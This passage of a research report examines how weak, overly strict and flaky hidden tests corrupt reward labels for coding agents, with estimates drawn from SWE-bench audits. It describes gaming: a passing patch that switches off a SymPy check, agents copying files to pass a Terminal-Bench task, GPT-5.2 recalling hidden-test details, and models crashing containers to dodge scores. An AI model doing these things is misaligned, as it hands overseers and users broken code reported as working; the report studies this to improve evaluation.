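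The study found 36 SWE-bench tasks with insufficient tests. Of these, 23 are in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and 26 are in SWE-bench Verified, with some in both. In Lite, 599 patches had passed the original tests for those 23 tasks, and the new tests showed that 170 of them (28%) were wrong. In Verified, 92 of 584 (16%) were wrong.

One of these tasks concerns seaborn, a Python plotting library, whose PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. Resolving the issue requires making the function handle missing values. The original test only uses data in which both x and y have missing values. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. That works when x and y have the same number of missing values, but if only x has one, the function raises an error instead of fitting a curve.

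The 28% and 16% apply only to tasks that Yu and colleagues had already identified as weak. Going by the published scores, the 45 agents on their Verified leaderboard passed about 7,500 times, so the 92 wrong patches are about 1.2% of passes. Yu and colleagues also fixed the program that reads the test logs, which sometimes mistook a line of description for the name of a test. That raised the total to 169 wrong patches, or 2.3%. These are minimum figures, because a weak suite was found only if GPT-4o happened to write a test that exposed it. The false passes are also persistent errors, since each weak suite in Verified passed three or four wrong patches on average.

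Wang and colleagues looked harder at fewer patches. They took 877 patches with which three agents had passed SWE-bench Verified tasks, and first ran every available test file in each repository instead of only the changed ones. This exposed 68 patches (7.8%) that broke existing behaviour. They then used their own tool, PatchDiff, to search for differences from the gold patch:

1. PatchDiff runs the existing tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
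2. It shows GPT-4o-mini both patches and one of these functions, and asks for a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other.
3. It runs each test 20 times under each patch, and keeps the test only if it passes every time under one and fails at least once under the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or about 30%. Of these, 215 had passed the check against all the repository's own tests.

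### Why a difference may not be an error

A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct. The issue may not specify the behaviour, the new test may use an input that the program was never meant to accept, or the gold patch may include a change unrelated to the issue.

One issue in Matplotlib, another plotting library, reports that Python cannot save a figure because it cannot save the figure's canvas attribute. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out when saving and sets it to empty on loading. The gold patch makes the canvas available again after loading. The issue doesn't specify which behavior users need, so Wang and colleagues could not decide whether the agent's patch was correct.

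They inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong, 4 right and 51 undecidable. Half of the 22 fixed the issue but broke something else. If the same proportion of all 260 patches is wrong, that makes about 74. Another 23 patches failed the repository's own tests but were missed by PatchDiff, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of all passes. If every undecidable patch were wrong, the share would be about 31%. The true share could be even higher, because PatchDiff can miss differences.

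More reviewers might not settle the undecided cases. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. True correctness, y, has a definite value only when the task clearly specifies what the code should do.

### A passing patch that switched off a check

SymPy, the mathematics library from the earlier kernS example, has a Point2D class that creates a point from two coordinates and rejects imaginary ones. According to the issue, when a user turns off SymPy's automatic evaluation of expressions, Point2D rejects even (1, 2), with an error about imaginary coordinates.

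The bug is in how Point2D uses im, which extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, im(1) remains an expression instead of becoming 0, and Python treats that expression as true. The gold patch rejects a coordinate only if SymPy can determine that its imaginary part is not zero. The patch from CodeStory, one of the three agents that Wang and colleagues studied, skips the check whenever evaluation is off.

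The point (1, 2) now works, and the patch passes the hidden suite. But SymPy now also accepts the point (I, 1), where I is the imaginary unit, which it should reject. PatchDiff's test uses this point and exposes the bug.

Suppose the model realised that it had disabled the check instead of repairing it, and gave its patch a 5% chance of being correct. As with the buggy median function, the model would lose most of the reward by being honest. Its estimate would earn 1 − (0.05 − 1)² = 0.0975, while stating 95% would earn 0.9975. A model that never noticed the problem and stated 95% in good faith would also earn 0.9975, so training would not reward it for looking more closely.

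### From wrong passes to the rate a

The figure of 11% is a share of passing patches, whereas a is a share of incorrect ones. Converting one to the other requires the number of patches that failed. Let w be the share of passing submissions that are wrong, and r the share of all submissions that pass. Wrong passes then make up wr of all submissions. If every failing submission is incorrect too, those add another 1 − r, so

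a = wr / (wr + 1 − r)

The three agents made 1,500 attempts, of which 877 passed and 623 did not. Of those that passed, 97 were wrong, so a, the share of incorrect attempts that pass, is 97/(97 + 623), or about 13%. If that rate applied evenly to all incorrect code, a model certain that its patch was broken would do best to state a 13% chance of passing.

False fails raise the figure, because they leave fewer incorrect patches among the failures. If a fifth of the 623 failing patches actually worked, a would be about 16%. If there were no false fails and all the undecidable patches were wrong, a would be about 30%.

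The same share of wrong passes implies very different values of a depending on how often the agent passes:

| Share of submissions that pass | Value of a if 11% of passes are wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 58.5% (the three agents together) | 13% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |

An agent that passes most of its tasks submits little incorrect code, so the same number of wrong passes makes up a larger fraction of that code. The share of wrong passes may well fall as models improve, and the lower rows are not a forecast for stronger models. But a low share does not guarantee a low a. The few incorrect patches that a strong model still writes may also be subtly wrong, which makes tests more likely to miss them.

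The leaderboard that Yu and colleagues examined gives a much lower figure. About 15,000 of its 22,500 attempts failed and 169 passed despite being wrong, so *a* is about 1%. Part of the gap arises because the agents passed only a third of the time on average. Even if 11% of their passes were wrong, *a* would be about 5%. The rest probably comes from how hard each team searched for wrong passes. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of passes were wrong just by running the repositories' remaining test files. That is more than three times the share that Yu and colleagues found with new tests and a better log reader.

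Loose terminology makes these numbers harder to compare. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a "false-positive rate" of 1.85%, which in statistics would normally mean the share of wrong programs that pass. Here it is the share of passing patches that were wrong, 4 of the 216 that differed from the reference solution. The figure is also low for reasons that do not apply to SWE-bench. The tests come from programming contests, whose organisers design them to catch wrong solutions, and the models only had to repair a nearly correct program.

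VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports what may be a direct measurement of a, the share of incorrect patches that pass the tests. The company Datacurve had ten model configurations attempt each of 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks three times, then used a language model to judge whether each patch worked. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time. Judging both passing and failing patches is the right design for measuring a, but the 8.5% could be a share of incorrect patches, passing patches or all attempts, and only the first of these is a. The judge model may also miss the same subtle bugs as the tests.

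### Audits that begin with failures

Some auditors inspect tasks instead of patches, and their findings depend heavily on which tasks they choose. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Such a sample is much more likely to include overly strict tests, which cause failures, than lenient ones, which can give false passes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used a filter based partly on records of failed attempts to select SWE-Bench Pro tasks for human review. The reviewers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

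Auditing every task, whether or not models fail it, avoids this bias. *Every benchmark is broken*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes such an audit of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 read each task's instructions, reference solution and tests, and rated the test coverage from 1 to 5. The auditor then reviewed the 15 tasks that scored 3 or lower. The auditor found that two had adequate tests, but lacked the expertise to judge three others.

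The lowest-scoring task asks the agent to recover lost changes from a repository's history and merge them. The tests check only the contents of the final files, and the agent can read a folder that contains copies of those files. An agent could pass by copying them without merging anything.

The same auditor later used a similar method on 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The most common faults were lenient tests and written requirements that went far beyond what the tests checked, either of which lets code pass without doing everything the task asks. One task from NodeBB, a program for running web forums, requires that users be able to register with an invitation token and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so a patch that still demands one can pass. The project's programmers had only adjusted existing tests to fit a change in the kind of input a function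 takes. Such tests can fail on the old code and pass on the new, which satisfies the fail-to-pass rule without checking any new behaviour.

The tests for another task in the sample, from a project called Flipt, are wrong. The original programmer made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests require this bug. Code with the bug passes and correct code fails, so J is negative for this task.

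The audit counts weak suites, not the incorrect patches that pass them, so it gives no value for a. But it suggests that a varies greatly between tasks. A patch that ignores the main request can pass the NodeBB task's suite, while a suite with good coverage would reject a similar omission on another task.

### What maintainers would reject

Human reviewers reject far more passing patches than any of these retests did. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 gold patches. METR did not tell them which patches people had written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although the projects had merged all of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR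 estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

A rejected patch can still do what the task asks. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and two of the reasons are functional errors, meaning that the patch did not properly resolve the issue or that it broke other code. These rejected patches are false passes if the maintainer was right. A third reason, code quality, covers wordy code and departures from the project's style. METR charts the reasons for each model but gives no overall figure for functional errors. The Decoder, a news site, reports that many rejections came from functional errors, so style does not explain the whole gap. The maintainers judged mostly by reading the code, because METR's setup gave them no tests to run.

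Counting every rejection as a false pass would considerably inflate *a*. For an agent that passes 60% of its tasks, *a* would be about 43% if half of those passes were wrong, over three times the estimate from PatchDiff.

The balance between functional errors and style objections also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for functional errors. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and drew only complaints about code quality. An estimate of *a* from one model's patches can therefore be wrong for its successor, or for the same model after further training.

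## How often do hidden tests fail code that does work?

Programmers who test their own fixes can write tests that are too strict as well as too weak. Their tests may check details that another working fix doesn't share, and so wrongly fail it.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that false fails are harder to prove than false passes. A single test that exposes a bug is enough to prove that a passing patch is wrong. When a patch fails, either the patch or the test may be wrong, and someone has to read an informally worded issue to decide which.

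### Tests that accept only one way of writing the fix

The Pylint issue described earlier asks for diagrams in which an argument declared as a string appears as "a : String". The test file imports the gold patch's get_annotation function near the top. If a patch has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly can therefore get the same result as an empty patch because of one function name.

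Hidden names cause many failures on other benchmarks too. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found that 25 of the 98 graded coding milestones in the SWE-Milestone benchmark had a test that depends on a name or file path the description neither states nor implies. Parts of a project with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. When Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

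Other tests require an exact output that the issue doesn't specify. OpenAI gave an example in 2024 from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where the test requires a particular warning message. The maintainers had settled its wording in the pull request discussion, which the model never sees. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django task about a date-selection widget that crashes when a request contains a very large year. The issue asks only that the crash stop, but the test requires the widget to return the string "0-0-0".

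### Tests that cover more than the task describes

A pull request often resolves several issues, but a benchmark task may describe only one of them. SymPy's nthroot_mod(a, n, p) finds numbers whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue in one task, the function misses the root 0 when p divides a. For example, nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17) should include 0, because 17 divides both 0⁵ and 17*17.

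The described bug needs only a short fix, which checks whether p divides the target and includes 0 if it does. But the original pull request resolved two other issues with the same function and also made it work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

However carefully a model read the issue text, it would not have helped here. A model could pass by rewriting the function far more thoroughly than anyone had asked, but a maintainer reviewing a small bug fix might not welcome that.

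### Tests that contradict the task

In the Flipt task mentioned earlier, the tests require the "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of". One test applies it to the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4]. Since 3 is not in the list, the operator should return true, but the test requires false. The project later fixed the operator, but the benchmark's tests come from the original, faulty change.

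If a model understands this operator and writes correct code, it scores best by stating a 0% chance that the code will pass the hidden tests. That earns at most 1 under the combined reward, while code that reproduces the bug can earn 2.

Some hidden tests contradict the task's instructions on trivial details. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

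### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to exclude such tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The audit mentioned earlier, which OpenAI published in February 2026, covered the 138 of those 500 that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team rechecked every problem they reported.

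OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks:

- 35.5% had tests that enforce implementation details, like the function name in the Pylint task. OpenAI calls these tests narrow.
- 18.8% had tests for functionality that the description leaves out, as in the nthroot_mod task. OpenAI calls these wide.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests can't have rejected much of its working code, but they might still reject working code from a model that makes different choices.

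Aggarwal and Hu gave the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They counted a task as too strict only if both models judged that its tests would reject some reasonable fix, and 117 tasks (23%) met that criterion. On tasks where human audits or agents' results had already settled the answer, the pair flagged 89% of the strict ones and 4% of the fair ones. Those were clear cases, so the pair is probably less accurate on borderline ones.

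### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose creators had tried to prevent false fails by adding to each task a list of requirements and a description of the names and interfaces that the tests use. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when it published an audit of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30%.

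OpenAI sorts the faults into four categories. Overly strict tests are its new name for narrow tests. Underspecified prompts omit something that the tests require and that a reader could not reasonably infer. Misleading prompts suggest the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. Low-coverage tests let incomplete code pass, so they produce false passes instead of false fails.

Low coverage also accounts for most of the disagreement between the two reviews. The agents named it as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%, a difference of about 39 of the 49 tasks that separate their totals. Without the tasks whose main fault is low coverage, the agents' total falls to 23% and the engineers' to 25%, so the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks have tests that can fail working code.

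In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticises OpenAI for publishing these findings without a verdict for each task. A developer who trains on similar data therefore can't just remove the tasks that OpenAI found broken. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to disclose the hidden requirements its tests assume.

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, released a revised version with Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. More than half of the repairs changed only the grading software. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never stated, and in another 15 the instructions contradicted the tests. These 156 tasks are 21% of the original benchmark, close to what remains of OpenAI's two figures.

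| Source | Benchmark | Tasks whose tests can fail working code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified (138 of 500 tasks audited) | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified | 23% |
| Dan and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | 21% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, agents | SWE-Bench Pro | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | SWE-Bench Pro | 25% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-Bench Pro | 35% |

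The 35% figure is the least certain of these because Aggarwal and Hu had no set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be fair, so they couldn't measure false alarms on that benchmark.

Dan and colleagues say they changed no reference solution. But *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* compares a sample of tasks in the two versions and finds three Flipt tasks in which the reference solution was rewritten and the old solution fails the new tests. The faulty operator may be among these changes, but the comparison does not show whether it is.

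In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model that solved 39.6% of the original benchmark and 70.2% of the revised one. Discarding 89 tasks could have raised the score to 45% at most, even if the model had failed all of them. The rest of the gain presumably comes from clearer instructions and repaired grading software, though these scores don't show how much each contributed.

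Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the revised tasks, so the hidden tests wrongly failed its code on at most four of them. But Dan and colleagues had used failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find faulty tasks, so a model that makes different coding choices may still fail strict tests that both of those models passed.

### The same faults in training tasks

A developer would apply a self-assessment reward to training tasks, which usually get less scrutiny than a famous benchmark. Liu and colleagues combined three public training sets and kept the 17,861 tasks whose tests ran properly and gave different results on the old code and the gold patch. They then had a language model examine each task, write trial patches and run the tests on them.

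The tests did not match the issue in 52.5% of the tasks. In most of these, the tests were too loose, but in about 4,000 tasks (23%) they were too restrictive or checked something other than what the issue described. In another 1,233 tasks (7%), the researchers could keep the tests only by adding their requirements to the issue. False fails are therefore likely to be at least as common in unfiltered training data as in the benchmarks.

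### From strict tests to the rate b

These are all shares of tasks, whereas b is the share of working submissions that fail. Aggarwal and Hu's second experiment allows a rough estimate of b. They collected patches from the 30 best submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. On the flagged tasks, 2,186 patches had failed the fail-to-pass tests but broken nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened those tests wherever they enforced a detail that the issue left open. The old code still had to fail the loosened tests, while the gold patch and the patches that had passed before still had to pass them.

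Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed. Some of these may be broken, because looser tests also let more bad code through. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen one requirement in tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 patches that had failed the original tests for these tasks, 29% then passed. Most of them came from five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly failed them.

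The 30 submissions made 15,000 attempts, of which about 11,200 passed. If those passes were all correct and the 1,331 rescued patches all worked, then

b = 1,331 / (1,331 + 11,200)

or about 11%. If loosening alone would have rescued 29% of the patches, as in the control group, only about 700 were false fails and b is about 6%. Both estimates leave out false fails on tasks that the two judges did not both flag, so the true rate could be higher.

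The average combines the flagged tasks with the other tasks, where the estimate assumes that b is 0. The 30 submissions passed only 1,076 of their 3,510 attempts at the flagged tasks. By the same calculation, the test suites for those tasks reject between 39% and 55% of working patches.

### Where a fair test ends and a false fail begins

All of these figures depend on what counts as a reasonable requirement, since hidden tests have to check some things the task does not spell out. The request for a median function did not cover lists of even length, but the definition of a median does, so failing the buggy version was correct.

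*Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. In one example, a specification requires a program to handle all valid JSON, a common data format, so a test may use any valid JSON file. If the specification asks for JSON and CSV, a test for YAML, a third format, adds an unstated requirement.

Aggarwal and Hu apply a similar idea on a scale from 1 to 4. At level 1, the tests check what the issue describes, and at level 2, they add only what a careful reader would infer. At level 3, they require one of several valid choices, such as an exact error message, and at level 4, they check how the programmer wrote the fix. The important distinction, between levels 2 and 3, is whether a competent developer could reasonably have chosen differently, even if most would have made the same choice as the maintainers.

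Drawing that line often requires reading the surrounding code. If every other function in a file raises a ValueError for bad input, a new function should probably do the same, even if the issue doesn't say so. OpenAI let its reviewing agents read the repository for this reason. Aggarwal and Hu's judges could not read it, so they may have flagged some requirements that were clear from nearby code.

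But nearby code can also mislead. In the Django date widget task, the widget already returned the submitted values for other invalid dates. An engineer who fixed the crash in the most natural way, by following that convention, would have failed the test, which required "0-0-0".

Exactly where the line falls between faulty and sound tasks matters less for b than for a count of faulty tasks. In Aggarwal and Hu's trial, the judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had cleared and that nearly every top submission passed. For example, one task's test requires a list in a fixed order. A reasonable patch could fail that test, but agents almost always choose the order that passes, so it produces few wrong labels.

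### General doubt or better guesses

Because strict suites penalise justified confidence, a model can learn either to lower its confidence everywhere or to recognise which tasks have strict tests.

Suppose a model knows that all its patches work. Suppose also, using the higher estimates above, that strict suites fail 55% of working patches and other suites fail none. About 19% of working submissions are for tasks with strict suites.

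| What the model reports for working code | Average self-assessment reward |
|---|---|
| 100% on every task | 0.894 |
| 89% on every task | 0.905 |
| 45% on tasks with strict tests, 100% on the rest | 0.953 |

A model gets very little extra reward from general doubt and about five times as much from spotting strict tests, so a model that can spot them has a much stronger incentive to learn to do so. The clues could be ordinary. For example, an issue that asks for a new feature without naming any functions leaves more room for a test to depend on an unstated name.

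The task reward also encourages the model to guess the maintainers' choices and write them into the code. Some of this is good engineering, since code that follows a project's conventions is easier to maintain, but some of it relies on knowledge of later releases, which is no use to a developer working on an unreleased feature. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's later releases, and its written reasoning included the remark "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

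A model that correctly guesses the maintainers' names gets fewer false fails than an equally capable model that chooses its own names, so b, like a, can differ between models.

### Is doubt about a vague request honest?

One defence of these labels is that a model should be less confident when a task is underspecified. If the request leaves a choice open, the model can't know whether it chose what the user wanted, and reporting 60% may be more honest than reporting 95%.

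*RealSWE* (Lee, 2026) compared real users' requests to coding agents with tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% were a problem statement with little or no further context, compared with only 7% of the benchmark tasks. Ordinary users therefore leave even more unsaid than people who write GitHub issues, and a model that always assumed it had understood them would often be wrong.

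The defence works when the user would care about the choice that the instructions leave open. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the instructions require the program to use a folder's name when an application has no name of its own. Two agent setups did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample" because the gold patch also removes ".app". A user would see that name on the screen and might well prefer one version. Dan and colleagues fixed the task by adding a sentence to the instructions.

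It does not work for the Pylint function. Someone who wants type hints in a diagram has no reason to care what an internal function is called. If the model reports 40% because the tests may require another name, the user will conclude that the diagrams are probably wrong when they are almost certainly right.

Even where a model should have some doubt about its code, training on hidden test results teaches it the wrong amount. The labels depend on how often maintainers happened to test a particular detail, which may have little to do with how often users would object to it. A user also can't tell from a single low confidence score whether to look for a bug or clarify the request. An explanation such as "I kept the .app ending because the instructions did not say to remove it" would make that clear.

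### Asking for two probabilities

A developer could instead ask the model for both the probability p that its code meets the stated request and the probability q that the grader will accept it. The model could then express doubt about the tests without expressing doubt about working code. For a careful Pylint patch, it might report 95% for p and 40% for q. If the patch then failed the tests, the model would score 1 − 0.40² = 0.84 on q and lose nothing on p.

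The probability of meeting the request is harder to train than the grader forecast, which hidden tests can score on every attempt. If hidden tests score both, the model does best by reporting q for each, and the two numbers are no longer distinct. If nothing scores the probability of meeting the request, the model has no incentive to make it accurate and might repeat the grader forecast or drift towards 100%.

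The request probability therefore needs more accurate labels, even if there are fewer of them. Engineers could review and label a sample of patches, or the labels could come from tasks whose tests have been audited for both excessive strictness and gaps. If the audit covered only strictness, some incorrect code would still pass.

Keeping only well-tested tasks may leave a set that isn't typical. Aggarwal and Hu found that harder tasks were more likely to have strict tests. A model that learned to rate its code only on the remaining, easier tasks might be overconfident on the hard ones. Reviewing a random sample of patches from all tasks would avoid this, but engineers would then have to judge the cases where the tests help least.

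Hathidara trained models to report a single number, as did Damani and colleagues, so their results do not show whether a model can distinguish the probability that its code passes the hidden tests from the probability that it meets the request. A simple first experiment would be to ask for both probabilities on tasks like the Pylint one, with and without the required function name in the issue. Adding the name should sharply raise the probability of passing but barely change the probability of meeting the request, because the diagrams work either way.

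## How do flaky tests, broken environments and timeouts corrupt the labels?

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same version of the code, perhaps because the machine was busy or a website was down. It may therefore fail a working patch only on some runs, whereas an overly strict test fails it every time. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022), a review of 651 articles and posts, cites a report from Google that about 16% of the company's tests were flaky.

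The causes vary, and an immediate rerun exposes only some of them.

| Cause | Example of a spurious failure | Would an immediate rerun expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A test waits one second for a background job that occasionally takes longer | Often |
| Test order | A test needs a file that another test creates | Only if the order changes |
| Unordered collections | A test expects a Python set of names in one order, but Python can change the order each time it starts | Often |
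| Network access | A test calls a website that is down for an hour | Not within that hour |
| Dates | A test treats 1 January 2026 as a date in the future | No |
| Changed dependencies | A new version of a package rewords an error message that a test checks | No |
| Machine load | Other jobs slow the machine, and the tests exceed their time limit | Only if the load changes |

### How many tasks have flaky suites?

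*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same code. Some suites occasionally failed even the gold patch. In two tasks involving Python sets, the gold patches sort the items and pass reliably, but some of the model's patches left them unsorted and passed only when Python happened to produce the expected order.

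Developers of newer training sets often filter out such tasks. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each gold patch three times in separate environments, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders, and kept a task only if all three runs gave the same results. This removed 6.8% of candidate tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, two public collections of training tasks. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) also required three matching runs but discarded only 2.9% of their candidates. Those candidates had already passed several other filters, and Li and colleagues' shuffling may have exposed more problems.

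All three figures are probably too low, because the filter can miss flaky suites. If a suite wrongly fails the gold patch on 20% of runs, three runs still agree 52% of the time, and the filter then keeps the task. If the suite fails on 1% of runs, they agree 97% of the time.

Running tests more times exposes more flaky ones, but slowly. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that ran whole test suites 10,000 times and still missed some flaky tests. The choice of machine also matters. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests on different hardware from the earlier study that had found them flaky. Only 62 were flaky again, and 61 passed every time in up to 100 runs. A developer should therefore check for flakiness on the machines that will grade the training attempts.

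Reading tests is a poor substitute for running them. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (Berndt, Kessel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models could identify flaky tests from their code, and the best results were only slightly better than guessing. Gültekin and colleagues examined the code and logs of 86 flaky tests that exercise whole applications, and could identify a cause for just 42% of them.

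### Small error rates in large suites

A submission has to pass every test, so even a tiny error rate per test can produce a much higher one for the whole suite. If each of 500 tests independently fails correct code on 0.1% of runs, a correct submission fails about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). At the same rate, about 5% of correct submissions would fail on the median SWE-bench task, which has 52 tests.

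Task rewards can tolerate such noise, but with the 500-test suite, a model that is certain its code is correct earns the highest expected reward by stating 61% confidence.

*The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes a common policy that software companies often use for flaky tests, which is to rerun a failed test and accept the code if any rerun passes. This works well for spurious failures because a test that wrongly fails on 20% of runs does so three times in a row only 0.8% of the time.

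The same policy also lets through code that works only some of the time. Suppose a hidden test gives the buggy median function a list of random length with no repeated values. The function is wrong whenever the length is even, so it passes about half the time. In three runs, it passes at least once 87.5% of the time.

| Rule for passing | Chance that working code fails, if the test wrongly fails 20% of runs | Chance that the buggy median function passes |
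|---|---|---|
| Pass a single run | 20% | 50% |
| Pass at least one of three | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| Pass at least two of three | 10.4% | 50% |
| Pass all three | 48.8% | 12.5% |

No rule in the table handles both cases well. Stricter rules reject more working code, and looser ones accept more broken code.

These figures also hold only if the runs are independent. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) distinguishes tests whose results vary independently, for example because of how the computer schedules parallel tasks, from tests whose results depend on hidden state, such as a leftover file. If a test needs a website that is down for an hour, three runs within that hour will all fail. Böhme suggests restoring the same state before each run, which containers make practical. The results will then be consistent, but every run can still give the same wrong result.

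### When the submitted code is unreliable

Rerunning a test until it passes can hide real bugs, because it treats every failure as an accident. The buggy median function, for example, passes only by chance. A patch that lets two parts of a program update the same record at once might lose data on one run in ten. Someone about to merge that patch would want to know about the data loss, so the failure should lower the model's confidence.

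Running the gold patch under the same conditions helps separate these cases from faults in the test or the machine. If the gold patch passes 100 of 100 runs and a submission passes 50, something about the submission causes the difference. If both pass about 80, the test or the machine is the more likely cause.

A submission that differs from the gold patch isn't necessarily wrong. In the tasks with Python sets, an unsorted result is a bug only if the issue asks for a particular order. Otherwise the test is too strict, and a correct patch gets a false fail on some runs.

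### What should a timeout or a crash count as?

Some attempts end before the tests can give a normal result, for example because the agent or the tests run out of time or the container runs out of memory. A developer can count these attempts as failures or leave them out, and either choice can distort the labels.

Counting every timeout as a fail makes the label depend partly on speed. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. They ran the same OpenAI models with two sets of agent software, Codex and Terminus-2. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with Codex. Most of that gap disappeared when they extended the limits up to 32-fold, so many of the failures happened because the setup was slow, not because the model could not solve the task.

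Leaving out crashed attempts creates a different bias, because good and bad attempts are not equally likely to crash. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that 5.8% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ended in infrastructure errors under strict resource limits, compared with 0.5% with no limits. Most of the attempts that crashed under the strict limits would have failed anyway.

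Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task that needs a lot of memory. Forty crash and would have failed anyway, and 30 of the other 60 pass. The model's real success rate is 30%, but if the developer drops the crashes, training on the remaining labels teaches it to state a 50% chance of success.

Infrastructure problems sometimes remove whole tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that such problems limited OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. If a training run lost tasks in the same way, mostly from projects that are hard to run, the model would get little feedback on its confidence in the code it writes for them.

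Dropping crashes also gives the model a way to avoid bad scores. If it expects to fail, it could use up the container's memory and get no score at all. Several benchmarks guard against this by considering who caused the problem:

- *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes attempts that outside service failures interrupt, but scores those in which the agent itself uses up the memory.
- *InfraDev* (2026) excludes faults in its own software, but gives a missing or empty patch zero because dropping it would reward models that give up.
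- *InfraBench* (2026) retries an attempt if the setup fails before the agent starts. After that, it grades timeouts and any damage the agent does, so an agent cannot earn a retry by breaking its environment.

This approach seems right, but the cause of a failure is not always clear. Anthropic describes a statistics task where some models start by installing several large Python packages. This works if the memory limit is generous, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the model has written any solution code. The model's choice to install the packages and the developer's memory limit together caused the crash.

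An agent can also run out of time before it states its confidence. Under Hathidara's rule, a missing confidence counts as 50%, so the self-assessment reward is 0.75 whether the code passes or fails. An honest forecast earns at least that much on average, so the model gains nothing by letting the time run out.

Sometimes a timeout reveals a real fault. A median function that compares every number with every other number is correct on short lists but could take hours on a list of a million. But if the gold patch takes 55 seconds and the limit is 60, a busy machine could make almost any patch time out.

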